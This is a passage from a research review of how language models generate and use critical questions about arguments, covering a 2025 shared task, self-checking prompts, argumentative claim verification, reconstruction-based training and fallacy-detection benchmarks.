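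Most systems did badly on some texts. In one, the debate moderator, Lester Holt, challenges Trump over a false claim. The systems were supposed to question Holt's argument, but many wrote further questions for Trump that took Holt's side. A team called Nompt designed its system to avoid this error by hiding the speaker's name and extracting the main points before writing questions. The organisers found no such errors in its questions about Holt, but it finished last with a score of 38.2, so aiming at the right argument is evidently not enough to produce a useful question.

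### Did supplying the schemes help?

Calvo Figueras and colleagues note that three of the top four teams reported gains from schemes. The teams' own comparisons are less encouraging.

Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2025), in *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025*, followed the theory most closely. Their system fills in the template for each scheme in the text, generates questions from Walton's list for that scheme, and ranks them to find the best three. Islam, Erana and Finlayson (2025), in *COGNAC at CQs-Gen 2025*, instead gave the model labelled questions about similar texts as examples, and tried adding descriptions of the schemes. Bhattacharjee, Rashfi and colleagues (2025), in *CUET_SR34 at CQs-Gen 2025*, added scheme names to a simplified version of the text.

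The table shows the percentage of useful questions on the public texts, according to automatic scoring.

| Study | Set-up | Without schemes | With schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* | Small questioner and judge | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| Islam and colleagues | Examples chosen by similarity of text | 83 | 81 |
| Islam and colleagues | Examples chosen by similarity of text and questions | 79 | 82 |
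| Zhou and colleagues | Plain prompt compared with the full pipeline | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| Kanadan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 72 |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Llama 3 8B with examples | 70.3 | 71.1 |

The six differences range from −2 to +3 points and average almost exactly zero. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same system twice on the test texts, it produced 57 useful questions the first time and 51 the second.

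The best result for schemes came from combining prompts with and without them. In the ELLIS Alicante experiments, a judge choosing from both sets of questions reached 62.4%, and 81% of its choices came from the prompt with schemes. But it had twice as many candidates as in the other conditions. When the team repeated the mixed set-up three times on all the public texts, the average was 57.2%.

Schemes may do more to prevent bad questions than to produce good ones. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the share of unhelpful or invalid questions fell from 17.7% with the plain prompt to 11.7% with the full pipeline. However, the share that the program could not match rose from 10.2% to 16.1%, so some bad questions may have gone unlabelled.

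A poor description of a scheme can make a model's questions less useful. The dataset includes some labels, such as "ERExpertOpinion", without defining them for participants. Zhou and colleagues at first used the ordinary expert opinion template for that label. When they dropped the templates for all the undefined labels and let the model work from the text alone, the share of useful questions rose from 68.3% to 72.2%.

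Detailed instructions about schemes can also make questions monotonous. Kanadan and colleagues found that their scheme-based prompt often led to rigid questions, and left it out of their final system. COGNAC and DayDreamer, two of the top four teams, produced the least varied questions in the competition.

Even these small effects come from favourable conditions, because human annotators had already labelled the schemes in every text. A checker working on new text would have to identify the schemes itself, with the error rates that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, among others, found.

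Walton's questions may still be useful to a checker. The 2024 comparison suggests that the templates are most valuable for covering points that models overlook, but systems in the competition submitted only their three best questions, so their scores didn't measure this coverage. A better test of schemes would measure how many of the important questions a system asks about an argument.

### Does a useful question find the flaw?

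A question is labelled "useful" if an answer to it could weaken the argument, so even a sound argument can receive three useful questions. Suppose Dr Lee is a leading bridge engineer who inspected the bridge last week, and other engineers agree with her, but her firm earns a bonus if the bridge reopens this month. A model that asked about Dr Lee's qualifications, the inspection and the other engineers would probably get full marks while missing the bonus, which is the only weakness in the appeal to Dr Lee.

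The benchmark cannot detect this failure because its annotators did not record which arguments were flawed or where the flaws were. It also scores each question separately, so three versions of one useful question would earn full marks.

A model can therefore do well with very little insight. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found that half of the questions from the Qwen models followed one of two patterns, one of them asking what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best average score, also relied heavily on "What evidence supports the claim that...?" These questions are often sensible, and Claude was better than Qwen at choosing which claims to ask about. But someone could write them for almost any argument without noticing what was wrong with it.

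The guidelines may even penalise a question that directly addresses the flaw. They classify a question as invalid if it introduces concepts not in the text, partly to keep out the model's own biases. If the text says nothing about payment, "Does Dr Lee's firm earn a bonus when the bridge reopens?" could fail, while the vaguer "Might Dr Lee be biased?" would pass. The rule is reasonable for a teaching tool that should not put ideas into a reader's head, but an auditor would want the specific question.

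There is some evidence that critical questions help people find faults. Calvo Figueras and Agerri cite a study by Elena Musi and colleagues in which people got better at spotting fallacies after using a chatbot that asked critical questions. They also cite Yi Song and colleagues, who found that the critical questions that annotators identified in essay evaluations helped predict the essays' grades. The questions came from a prepared database in Musi's study and from human annotators in Song's, so neither result shows that questions a model writes for a new text will have the same effect.

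A test of critical questions could borrow stricter standards from other research. *Tampered ML* (2026) plants a known flaw in a machine learning research design and checks whether a model's critique identifies it. To count as an exact match, the critique has to name the changed element, describe what is wrong with it, and claim that the flaw is really there. A critique that finds some other plausible flaw goes into a separate category. On the shared task's scale, a question about that other flaw would just be rated useful.

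*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) applies a similar principle to models that act as teachers. It counts general advice, such as considering "balanced perspectives", as an error if the teacher does not connect it to the exact problem in the sentence being discussed.

Another approach is to look for weaknesses before writing the questions. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes MAIKE, an essay tutor that reuses the questioner-and-judge design from ELLIS Alicante. An argument mining program identifies weak parts of an essay, and one of MAIKE's question generators starts from these and has to quote the relevant passage. The judge's first criterion is whether a question addresses a diagnosed weakness. This should produce more pointed questions if the diagnosis is right.

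A direct test would give a model arguments that each contain one planted flaw and count how often at least one of its three questions addresses that flaw. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* specifies, for each type of fallacy it covers, the critical question that the argument fails, so suitable material exists.

Such a test would need a baseline. If the flaw corresponds to one of Walton's six questions about expert opinion, someone who picked three of them at random would ask the right one half the time, and someone who asked all six would always ask it. An audit that covers the scheme's whole list and adds the model's own questions is therefore safer than one that lets a model choose the best three.

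## Do critical questions improve a model's own reasoning?

A model can check its draft against critical questions and revise it before answering. In the main experiment of this method, scores rose by about 5%. But the experiment was small and did not separate the effect of the questions from that of making several attempts.

### A plan, eight questions and a pass mark

Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024), in *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, have a model answer a problem in four steps:

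1. The model writes a plan that divides its reasoning into premises and conclusions, without giving a final answer.
2. The same model checks the plan against eight critical questions.
3. A program counts the favourable answers. If there are at least seven, the plan passes. Otherwise the model starts again with a new plan. After five failed rounds the pass mark drops to five, and after ten the latest plan goes through whatever its score.
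4. The model follows the plan to produce its final answer.

The questions are meant to cover the parts of Toulmin's model. Slightly shortened, they are:

| Question | Part of Toulmin's model |
|---|---|
| Does the reasoning start from clearly defined premises? | Data |
| Do evidence or accepted facts support the premises? | Data |
| Does the reasoning connect premises and conclusions logically? | Warrant |
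| Are those connections valid? | Warrant |
| Is the reasoning free of fallacies and logical errors? | Warrant, backing |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | Claim |
| Is the reasoning consistent with established knowledge? | Backing |
| Is the conclusion plausible and reasonable? | Claim, qualifier, rebuttal |

In one of the test problems, oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and the model must decide whether bananas therefore cost more than both. Llama 3.1 70B answered "false" when asked directly, but correctly answered "true" when it went through the four steps.

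These questions are the same for every problem, so the model doesn't have to identify a scheme and can't mislabel one. But it also loses the schemes' lists of likely exceptions. For the appeal to Dr Lee, the eight questions would prompt a model to check whether there is evidence for the premises, but not whether her firm earns a bonus. Exceptions belong under Toulmin's "rebuttal", which only the last question covers, and that question is just about whether the conclusion is plausible.

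The pass mark is also more lenient than Walton's theory, in which one critical question without an adequate answer is enough to suspend an argument. Here a plan can pass with one unfavourable answer, or with three after the fifth round. An invalid step should produce several unfavourable answers, because four of the questions cover logic in slightly different words, but a false premise might produce only one, and the plan could then pass.

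### Five models and forty questions

Castagna and colleagues tested the method on 40 questions, half on reasoning and half on maths, from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in eight subjects. GPT-4o was given a reference answer for each question and scored every response from 1 to 10. The table gives the mean scores for a plain prompt, a prompt that asks the model to think step by step, and the full method.

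| Model | Reasoning: plain | Step by step | Full method | Maths: plain | Step by step | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.95 | 9.25 | 9.80 | 9.80 |
| GPT-4o | 8.30 | 8.20 | 8.45 | 9.50 | 8.95 | 9.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.45 | 8.25 | 8.90 | 8.75 | 8.85 | 9.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.05 | 7.50 | 8.40 | 8.95 | 9.35 | 9.55 |
| Nemotron 51B | 6.75 | 7.70 | 7.30 | 8.75 | 8.55 | 9.15 |

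The full method scored higher in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the other two prompts and tied in one. In the remaining comparison, Nemotron scored higher in reasoning with the step-by-step prompt. The reported gain of about 5% is the average increase in score over all 20 comparisons, so it does not mean that 5% more answers were correct. Compared with the plain prompt alone, the average gain was 0.37 points in reasoning and 0.51 in maths.

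Each mean comes from only 20 answers. Llama's improvement in reasoning, from 8.05 to 8.40, is seven points across those 20 answers, and a single answer going from very bad to good could account for all of it. The consistent direction across five models is better evidence than any single score, although all five answered the same questions.

The scoring also involved some human discretion. To reduce random variation, Castagna and colleagues prompted GPT-4o until it had given an answer the same score three times. They prompted it again when it marked an answer down for being too long, and repeated the reference answer when GPT-4o seemed to have overlooked it. These corrections are reasonable, but the one about length would favour the full method if its answers tended to be longer. GPT-4o also scored its own answers alongside those of competing models. Castagna and colleagues had considered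 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the stronger judge of reasoning, but its free plan allowed fewer requests.

### How much did the questions contribute?

To find out whether the questions mattered, Castagna and colleagues ran two of the models again with steps 2 and 3 removed, so that each wrote one plan and followed it. The last column below is the questions' share of the total gain:

share = (full method − plan only) / (full method − plain prompt)

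| Model and subject | Plain prompt | Plan only | Full method | Share due to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning | 8.05 | 8.30 | 8.40 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, maths | 8.95 | 9.25 | 9.55 | 50% |
| Nemotron 51B, reasoning | 6.75 | 6.85 | 7.30 | 82% |
| Nemotron 51B, maths | 8.75 | 9.00 | 9.15 | 38% |

Across the four rows, the questions account for about half of the gain and planning for the rest. The shares for single rows are much less certain. The questions added two points across 20 answers for Llama's reasoning and nine for Nemotron's. A single answer rising from a score of 1 to 10 would also add nine points. The Nemotron row is the strongest evidence for the questions, but just asking for step-by-step reasoning did even better there.

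Even the half credited to the questions may not come from their content. The plan-only version allows one attempt, whereas the full method allows up to ten plans, and extra attempts often help by themselves. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the outcomes of debates and court cases. Without any critical questions, its accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when it answered five times and they took the majority answer.

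Consistent with this explanation, Castagna and colleagues never saw the method produce an answer that the model could not also give without it. The method made the correct answer more likely when the model could already give it. The eight questions may therefore work mainly as a filter on repeated attempts, and a majority vote might do the same.

A fair test would let a second group of models make as many attempts and write as much text as the first, but with an ordinary instruction such as "check your reasoning and correct any mistakes". If the second group did as well as the first, the wording of the questions would hardly matter. A third group could use Walton's critical questions for the scheme in each argument, to show whether his lists add anything.

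There seems to be no published replication on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. All five models in the experiment date from 2024. As *TRACE* notes, newer models often plan, check and revise without being told to, so an external plan and a general checklist may add less. MT-Bench would also be a poor test for them, because some of the 2024 models already scored above 9 in maths with a plain prompt.

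### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

A model may repeat a mistake when it checks its own work. If Llama misreads a premise while writing the plan, it can misread it the same way when it checks whether the plan is sound. *TRACE* argues that a model's answer and its later checks are samples from closely related distributions, so their agreement may reflect the model's tendencies more than the facts.

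Research on self-correction gives this objection some support. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes revision based on outside feedback, such as search results or a program's output, from "intrinsic" self-correction, in which the model has only its own judgment. It cites a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. Critical-Questions-of-Thought is intrinsic because the same model writes the plan and answers the questions.

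*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates three abilities: noticing that there is an error, locating it and fixing it. Three models each attempted 500 maths problems and then tried to correct their answers without help. GPT-3.5 got 66% right at first and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while DeepSeek got 94% right and corrected only 16.7%. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes. This is plausible, but DeepSeek made only about 30 errors and corrected about five, so three more corrections would have matched GPT-3.5's rate.

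Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them, so most of its corrections cannot have come from recognising a mistake. It probably solved some of the problems again and happened to get them right. Similarly, a model in the MT-Bench experiment might answer the critical questions badly and still improve because it wrote a new plan.

Self-checking can also do harm, since a model may abandon a correct answer. Let *a* be its initial accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers it fixes, and *s* the share of right answers it spoils. Then:

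new accuracy = a + (1 − a) × f − a × s

With the figures above, fixing errors would add about nine percentage points to GPT-3.5's accuracy, and the check would help overall if it spoiled fewer than about 14% of the correct answers. For DeepSeek, it would add only one point, and spoiling just over 1% of the correct answers would cancel the gain. The more accurate a model already is, the fewer false alarms it takes for checking to do more harm than good. In Bąba and Chudziak's test, Gemini wrongly flagged 9.8% of the correct argument graphs. A false alarm doesn't always lead to a wrong revision, but at that rate, only a small share would have to do so to cancel a gain as small as DeepSeek's.

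### Better guidance, another role or outside evidence

Defenders of self-correction can reply that a vague request to "check again" is a weak test of it. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) argues that models often struggle to correct deeper errors without structured or verified guidance. It proposes that a model first write an abstract description of the task, then use it to guide the revision. Smaller models can use a description written by a larger one. Critical questions are also structured guidance, which is a reason to expect them to work better than a vague request. But they are not verified guidance, because the model can answer "yes" to all eight.

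A model may judge better when it isn't defending its own answer. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) examined how models respond to rebuttals and measured how much more often they gave up wrong answers than right ones. The difference was greatest, at 24.6 points, when a model compared the two sides as a judge. A self-checking program could therefore present the model's plan to it as somebody else's work.

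In the same experiments, models accepted rebuttals more often when the reasoning was more detailed, whether or not it was correct. So a model may drop a sound argument if a critical question leads it to write a long, convincing objection. Asking whether Dr Lee is biased could have this effect even when there is no evidence that she is.

The most direct reply is to let the model look things up or consult a second model. A language model cannot discover whether Dr Lee inspected the bridge by thinking harder about her statement, but it might find the inspection report. In Han and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, the benefit of retrieval depended on the evidence. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 68.0% from memory and 78.0% with ten retrieved items of evidence. On CONFACT, where sources often conflict, retrieval made almost no difference (78.6% without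 it and 78.2% with it).

Han and colleagues then used Dung's method to help the model weigh conflicting sources. They treated each piece of evidence as an argument. When two contradicted each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacked the other, and a program computed the grounded extension. The model received all the evidence, the scores and a list of the accepted items. This raised its accuracy on CONFACT to 80.3%.

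One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the report below it attributed the tear to vomiting. The model answered yes from the retrieved text alone, but no when it was given the accepted items and the credibility scores, which favoured the body of the report over its headline.

The scores and the list helped only when used together. With the list of accepted items alone, accuracy was 76.7%, below the 78.2% for evidence with no annotations. The list could not help in most cases, because the program accepted every item in 73% of the CONFACT cases and 82% of the AVeriTeC cases.

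### Computing the verdict from arguments

In all the methods above, the model gives the final answer. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use a formula instead. A language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. In a larger version, it also writes one argument for and one against each of those two. The formula then combines the strengths, and the system classifies the claim as true if the result is above 0.5.

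Suppose a claim starts with a score of *b*, its supporting argument has strength *s* and its attacking argument has strength *t*. The rule is:

- If s is at least t, the claim's strength is b + (1 − b) × (s − t).
- If t is greater than s, it is b − b × (t − s).

The program first combines the strengths of multiple supporting arguments as 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)..., and does the same for attacking arguments. It calculates strengths from the outermost arguments inwards.

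For example, suppose the claim that the bridge is safe starts at 0.5, and Dr Lee's statement supports it with a strength of 0.8. The claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Now suppose the charge that her firm earns a bonus attacks her statement with a strength of 0.6. Her statement falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32, and the claim falls to 0.66. No attack on her statement can take the claim below 0.5, which is how an undercutting objection should work. But the system still classifies the bridge as safe at 0.66, because a claim with a neutral start counts as true if it has one badly weakened argument for it and none against it.

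Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets cover common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that take several steps to answer (StrategyClaim) and medical exam problems (MedClaim). The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over seven models that included Mixtral, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
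|---|---|---|---|
| Direct true-or-false question | 72.4 | 66.4 | 60.4 |
| Chain of thought | 74.3 | 67.7 | 62.3 |
| Model's confidence in the claim | 72.4 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| Arguments, with the claim starting at the model's confidence | 73.6 | 66.1 | 58.1 |
| Arguments, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 66.6 | 59.6 | 55.1 |

Freedman and colleagues describe the method's accuracy as comparable with chain of thought. That is fair for the better version, but most of that version's accuracy comes from the model's initial assessment of the claim. Adding arguments changed accuracy by about one percentage point in either direction. When the verdict depended on the arguments alone, accuracy was three to seven points lower.

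Han and colleagues found a larger gap with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 2,186 predictions about debates, court cases and similar disputes, the argumentative method scored 65.7%, while asking the model directly scored 74.4%. For the argumentative method, they gave every claim a starting score of 0.5, which was generally the weaker setting in the earlier study. Their own version of the method scored 78.4%. It writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate and takes its starting score from a second model that specialises in choosing between fixed options.

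That second model scored 77.0% by itself, so the arguments added 1.4 points. They helped most when the model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33, so a designer might use argument graphs only when the model is unsure. Han and colleagues also gave DeepSeek the same arguments, scores and links and let it decide the answer instead of the formula. Accuracy was then 75.1%, about three points lower.

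The main attraction of these systems is that users can see and change what produced the verdict. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it had given a fallacious counterargument a strength of 0.9. When a user lowered this to 0.5, the verdict became "true". Freedman and colleagues also prove that adding or strengthening an argument in favour of a claim can never lower the claim's score. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) provides an interface in which users can add their own arguments to the graph.

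The reasons a model gives in an ordinary explanation may not be the ones that led to its answer. In an argumentative system, the listed arguments do determine the result, but they may be false or badly scored, and a user who wants a particular verdict can get it by changing the scores. Critical questions would help here by giving users specific reasons to raise or lower a score.

In a later version, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*) train the model by rewarding it for arguments that lead the formula to the correct verdict, and train a separate scorer in a similar way. They also add a third verdict, "uncertain", for scores near the middle. The bridge claim at 0.66 could come out as uncertain, depending on where the designer sets the limits. On two datasets, this method beat earlier argumentative systems and was competitive with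 direct answers. However, a model trained this way learns which arguments produce the right label, and these are not necessarily the ones a careful critic would choose.

### Training on reconstructed arguments

Students of critical thinking learn to set out an argument's premises and conclusion before judging it. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, tested whether this exercise also helps language models. They collected 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, a *New York Times* opinion series and other sources. More than half were written by models. An automatic system then produced a reconstruction of each one:

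1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks for fallacies, then lists the argument's stated and unstated premises and its conclusion.
2. It translates these into formal logic.
3. A program checks whether the premises guarantee the conclusion and removes any that the proof does not need. Arguments with a formal fallacy skip this step, because a faithful reconstruction of them should be invalid.
4. The model translates the result back into English and judges whether it is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If it isn't, the process starts again with feedback.

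In one example, the argument is that a society that allows contraception should also allow abortion, because both prevent the development of a potential human being. The first reconstruction relied on a rule about anything that prevents this development. Claude objected that the rule would include celibacy, which was clearly not what the writer meant. The next version mentioned only contraception and abortion.

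Walton's schemes had a minor role in this work. Ryu and colleagues tried two lists of argument types in the first step: Walton's 60 schemes, and a short list of deduction, induction, abduction (inference to the best explanation) and analogy. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the reconstructions made with Walton's list in 46.5% of direct comparisons, so the longer list was no better and possibly slightly worse. It is unclear which list they used to produce the final training data, so the benefits of training cannot be credited to Walton's schemes.

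The data do not teach critical questioning either. To make a defeasible argument deductively valid, the system adds a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". As with the bear tracks, the added premise does not indicate where the argument might fail.

Ryu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on the reconstructions and then on each of seven tasks. The table compares the results with those of the same models trained on the task alone. Scores are accuracy or macro F1, depending on the task.

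| Task | 4B: task only | 4B: with reconstructions | 8B: task only | 8B: with reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing argument quality (WebisArgQuality20) | 39.4 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 37.8 |
| Choosing the more convincing argument, with reasons (UKPConvArg2) | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 92.9 |
| Predicting persuasion online (WebisCMV20) | 53.8 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Judging novelty (ArgsNovel) | 52.0 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 53.4 |
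| Finding the unstated premise (ArgRC) | 86.5 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| Legal argument (LegalArg) | 47.2 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| Logical reasoning (ReClor) | 74.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 | 85.4 |

All 14 scores improved, by an average of 3.6 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger one. The largest gains were in legal argument, on a test with only 98 questions. Ryu and colleagues also got most of that improvement with AAAC, an older collection of artificial deductive arguments, which brought the larger model to 61.6. The legal gains may therefore come from practice at setting out almost any argument.

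Ryu and colleagues included a control that the MT-Bench experiment lacks, also training the models on ordinary prose analyses of arguments, about as long as the reconstructions. The models trained on reconstructions did better on all seven tasks at both sizes, so the structure seems to have helped beyond the effect of extra training text. Reconstructions that had not been through the faithfulness check produced smaller gains, so their quality mattered too.

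The results were more mixed for instruction-tuned models that got no further training on the tasks. Across two such models, 11 scores rose and three fell. One model's score on legal argument fell by 3.7 points.

Most of these tasks ask a model to judge or complete arguments that other people wrote. ReClor comes closest to testing the model's own reasoning, and on it the smaller model gained five points but the larger gained only one. Including fallacious arguments in the training data made the results worse, which Ryu and colleagues attribute to how rarely fallacies appear in the seven tasks. A model meant to find faults in its own reasoning would presumably need examples of fallacious arguments.

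## Can models tell a sound use of a scheme from a fallacious one?

The same scheme can be used well or badly, and a checker that only recognises the scheme will treat both uses alike. Experiments from 2023 to 2026 suggest that models often make this mistake, although how often depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

### Fallacies as failed critical questions

On Walton's account, many fallacies are good patterns of argument badly used: an appeal to authority becomes a fallacy when it fails a critical question. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence built a pair of examples for *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild* (2023). Slightly shortened, they are:

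| | Sound | Fallacious |
|---|---|---|
| Major premise | Professor Whittaker is a professor of virology | Stephen Hawking was an expert on AI |
| Minor premise | Whittaker said that sneezing can spread viruses | Hawking said that AI could end the human race |
| Conclusion | Sneezing can spread viruses | AI could end the human race |

The two arguments have the same form, and the flaw in the second isn't visible from its wording. A reader has to know that Hawking was a physicist to see that the argument fails the field question.

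Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, explains that such arguments fool people because people rely on quick rules of thumb that are reasonable but sometimes lead to an unjustified conclusion. Trusting experts is one such rule, and the Hawking argument exploits it. *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy* (2014) suggests, more specifically, that people confuse expertise with administrative authority. The council leader may have the power to reopen the bridge, but this doesn't make the leader's word good evidence that the bridge is safe.

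Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence count an argument as fallacious if it fails any of its critical questions. This rule is convenient for experiments but rather strict. If Dr Lee inspected the bridge in poor light, her opinion is weaker evidence, but few people would call an appeal to it a fallacy.

### Fourteen hand-built arguments

The Whittaker and Hawking arguments belong to a set of fourteen, with one sound and one fallacious argument for each of seven schemes. In another pair, the sound argument is that we should doubt Steve's claim that a classmate copied his exam, because Steve has cheated in exams before. The fallacious one is that we should doubt a chief executive's sales report because the executive was convicted of drink-driving at college.

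Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence tested RoBERTa, which they trained on Reddit comments and US presidential debates, and GPT-4, which they used without extra training. In one version of the task, each model chose among four named fallacies and "none". In the other, it only said whether the argument was a fallacy.

| Model | Task | Fallacies flagged (of 7) | Sound arguments flagged (of 7) | Pairs told apart (of 7) |
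|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Name the fallacy, if any | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| RoBERTa | Fallacy or not | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | Name the fallacy, if any | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Fallacy or not | 7 | 2 | 5 |

RoBERTa scored a macro F1 of 0.80 on the "fallacy or not" task when the test arguments came from the same sources as its training data. But it labeled nearly all of the fourteen hand-built arguments fallacious and classified only eight correctly, which is close to chance. It had probably learned what typical fallacious comments look like.

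GPT-4 caught every fallacy whether or not it had to name the type, but it wrongly flagged far fewer sound arguments as fallacies when it didn't have to. Its two remaining mistakes were about personal attacks, and one of them is debatable. In that example, a salesman recommends petrol cars as more reliable but drives an electric one, and the argument, which is labelled sound, concludes that his case for petrol cars is not valid. His choice of car is a reason to trust him less, but it doesn't refute his claim about reliability, so GPT-4 had some grounds for calling the argument a fallacy. Because the test had only fourteen arguments, one disputed label noticeably affects the results.

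### Answering the questions before judging

A model might judge better if it had to answer the critical questions first. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025), in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, propose a system that works in this way:

1. One model labels the argument with one of 20 schemes.
2. The program looks up the critical questions for that scheme, all reworded so that the answer is yes or no.
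3. A second model answers each question.
4. An unfavourable answer marks the argument as potential misinformation, and the question it failed serves as the explanation.

To train and test the system, they had an OpenAI model write 4,000 arguments on a hundred topics, from nuclear energy to bullfighting. Experts kept 3,566 of these and answered 4,687 critical questions about 1,794 of them. The questions cover ten schemes, but not expert opinion. The experts often disagreed about the answers (a kappa of 0.42), so some of the answers treated as correct are open to dispute.

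Models labelled the scheme almost perfectly on the generated arguments and much less accurately on real debates, as in other studies. The table shows macro F1, as a percentage, for answering the questions. The last column gives the results when the model also received supporting evidence that the experts had collected.

| Model | Argument only | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 70.7 | 73.9 |
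| GPT-4 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 28.7 | 34.6 |

When the correct answer was no, GPT-4 still answered yes 53% of the time. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence interpret this as a tendency to accept information as valid. That interpretation is mostly fair, but for about a quarter of the 26 critical questions, such as whether other causes could interfere with an effect, a yes counts against the argument.

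RoBERTa was better balanced but still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. One wrong answer is enough for a sound argument to be classified as fallacious. If accuracy were 75% on each question and errors were independent, a sound argument with three critical questions would pass all of them only 42% of the time. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence scored the two stages separately, so they don't report how often the complete system recognises a fallacy.

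The rule in step 4 can also be too harsh. In the worked example, someone argues that gun owners should need background checks and training, much as drivers need a licence. One critical question for arguments from analogy is whether the two cases differ in ways that weaken the comparison. The checker answers yes, because driving a car is very different from owning a gun, and labels the argument potential misinformation. But any two cases differ in some way, so the checker should have asked whether these differences matter for licensing.

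### What fallacy benchmarks leave out

A fallacy benchmark normally contains examples of several types of fallacy, plus texts labelled "valid" or "none", which means only that they are not fallacious. *A Dataset of News Comments with Common Logical Fallacies* (2024) introduced CoCoLoFa, the largest collection discussed here. It has 7,706 comments on news articles and covers eight types of fallacy, including appeal to authority, hasty generalisation and slippery slope.

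A detector's false-positive rate is the share of valid texts it flags by mistake. A benchmark meant to show that a detector can judge arguments should include sound appeals to experts and well-supported slippery slopes among its valid texts. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* calls these scheme-matched valid arguments, which use the same scheme as a fallacy but answer the critical question that the fallacy fails. Without them, a detector can do well just by flagging every argument that uses one of the eight schemes.

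Two annotators looked for scheme-matched arguments in the valid classes of four benchmarks and found three among 183 texts.

| Benchmark | Texts examined | Scheme-matched valid arguments | Other arguments | Not arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Reddit comments | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| MAFALDA | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 |
| Total | 183 | 3 | 95 | 85 |

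These arguments are so few that even terrible performance on them would hardly affect the overall score. If they made up 2% of the valid class, and a detector flagged 59% of them and 17% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate would be about 17.8%, compared with 17% without them.

The frequency of such arguments in the text an auditor wants to check matters more. They may be rare in news comments, but a careful answer from a language model should cite relevant experts and draw on adequate samples. If half of sound arguments were scheme-matched, the same detector would flag 38% of all sound arguments.

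### Scheme Foils and the wrong-scheme control

To test detectors on the missing cases, the researchers created a collection called Scheme Foils. For each fallacious comment, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two sound arguments on the same topic, of similar length and in the same casual style. One used the fallacy's own scheme and the other used a different one. Applied to the bridge, a set could look like this:

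| Version | Argument | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original fallacy | My dentist says the bridge is safe, so reopen it. | Appeal to authority |
| Scheme-matched | The engineer who inspected the bridge says it's safe, so reopen it. | None |
| Wrong-scheme | Lorries will widen the cracks, water will get in and rust the steel, and then we'll lose the bridge for years. Fix the cracks first. | None |

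A second model, DeepSeek, removed arguments that had drifted from their instructions. This left 655 scheme-matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments based on CoCoLoFa.

The main detector was ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on CoCoLoFa. It flagged as fallacious 16.6% of the benchmark's own valid comments and 58.9% of the scheme-matched arguments. When they trained it on Reddit comments instead and tested it on arguments based on Reddit, the figures were 5.7% and 62.0%.

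Some of the generated arguments might have been fallacious, so three people checked a sample of 72 and confirmed 67 as valid. ModernBERT flagged 57% of the confirmed arguments from CoCoLoFa, so faulty examples explain very little of the gap. The annotators confirmed the lowest share of arguments for hasty generalisation (six of nine) and appeal to authority (seven of nine).

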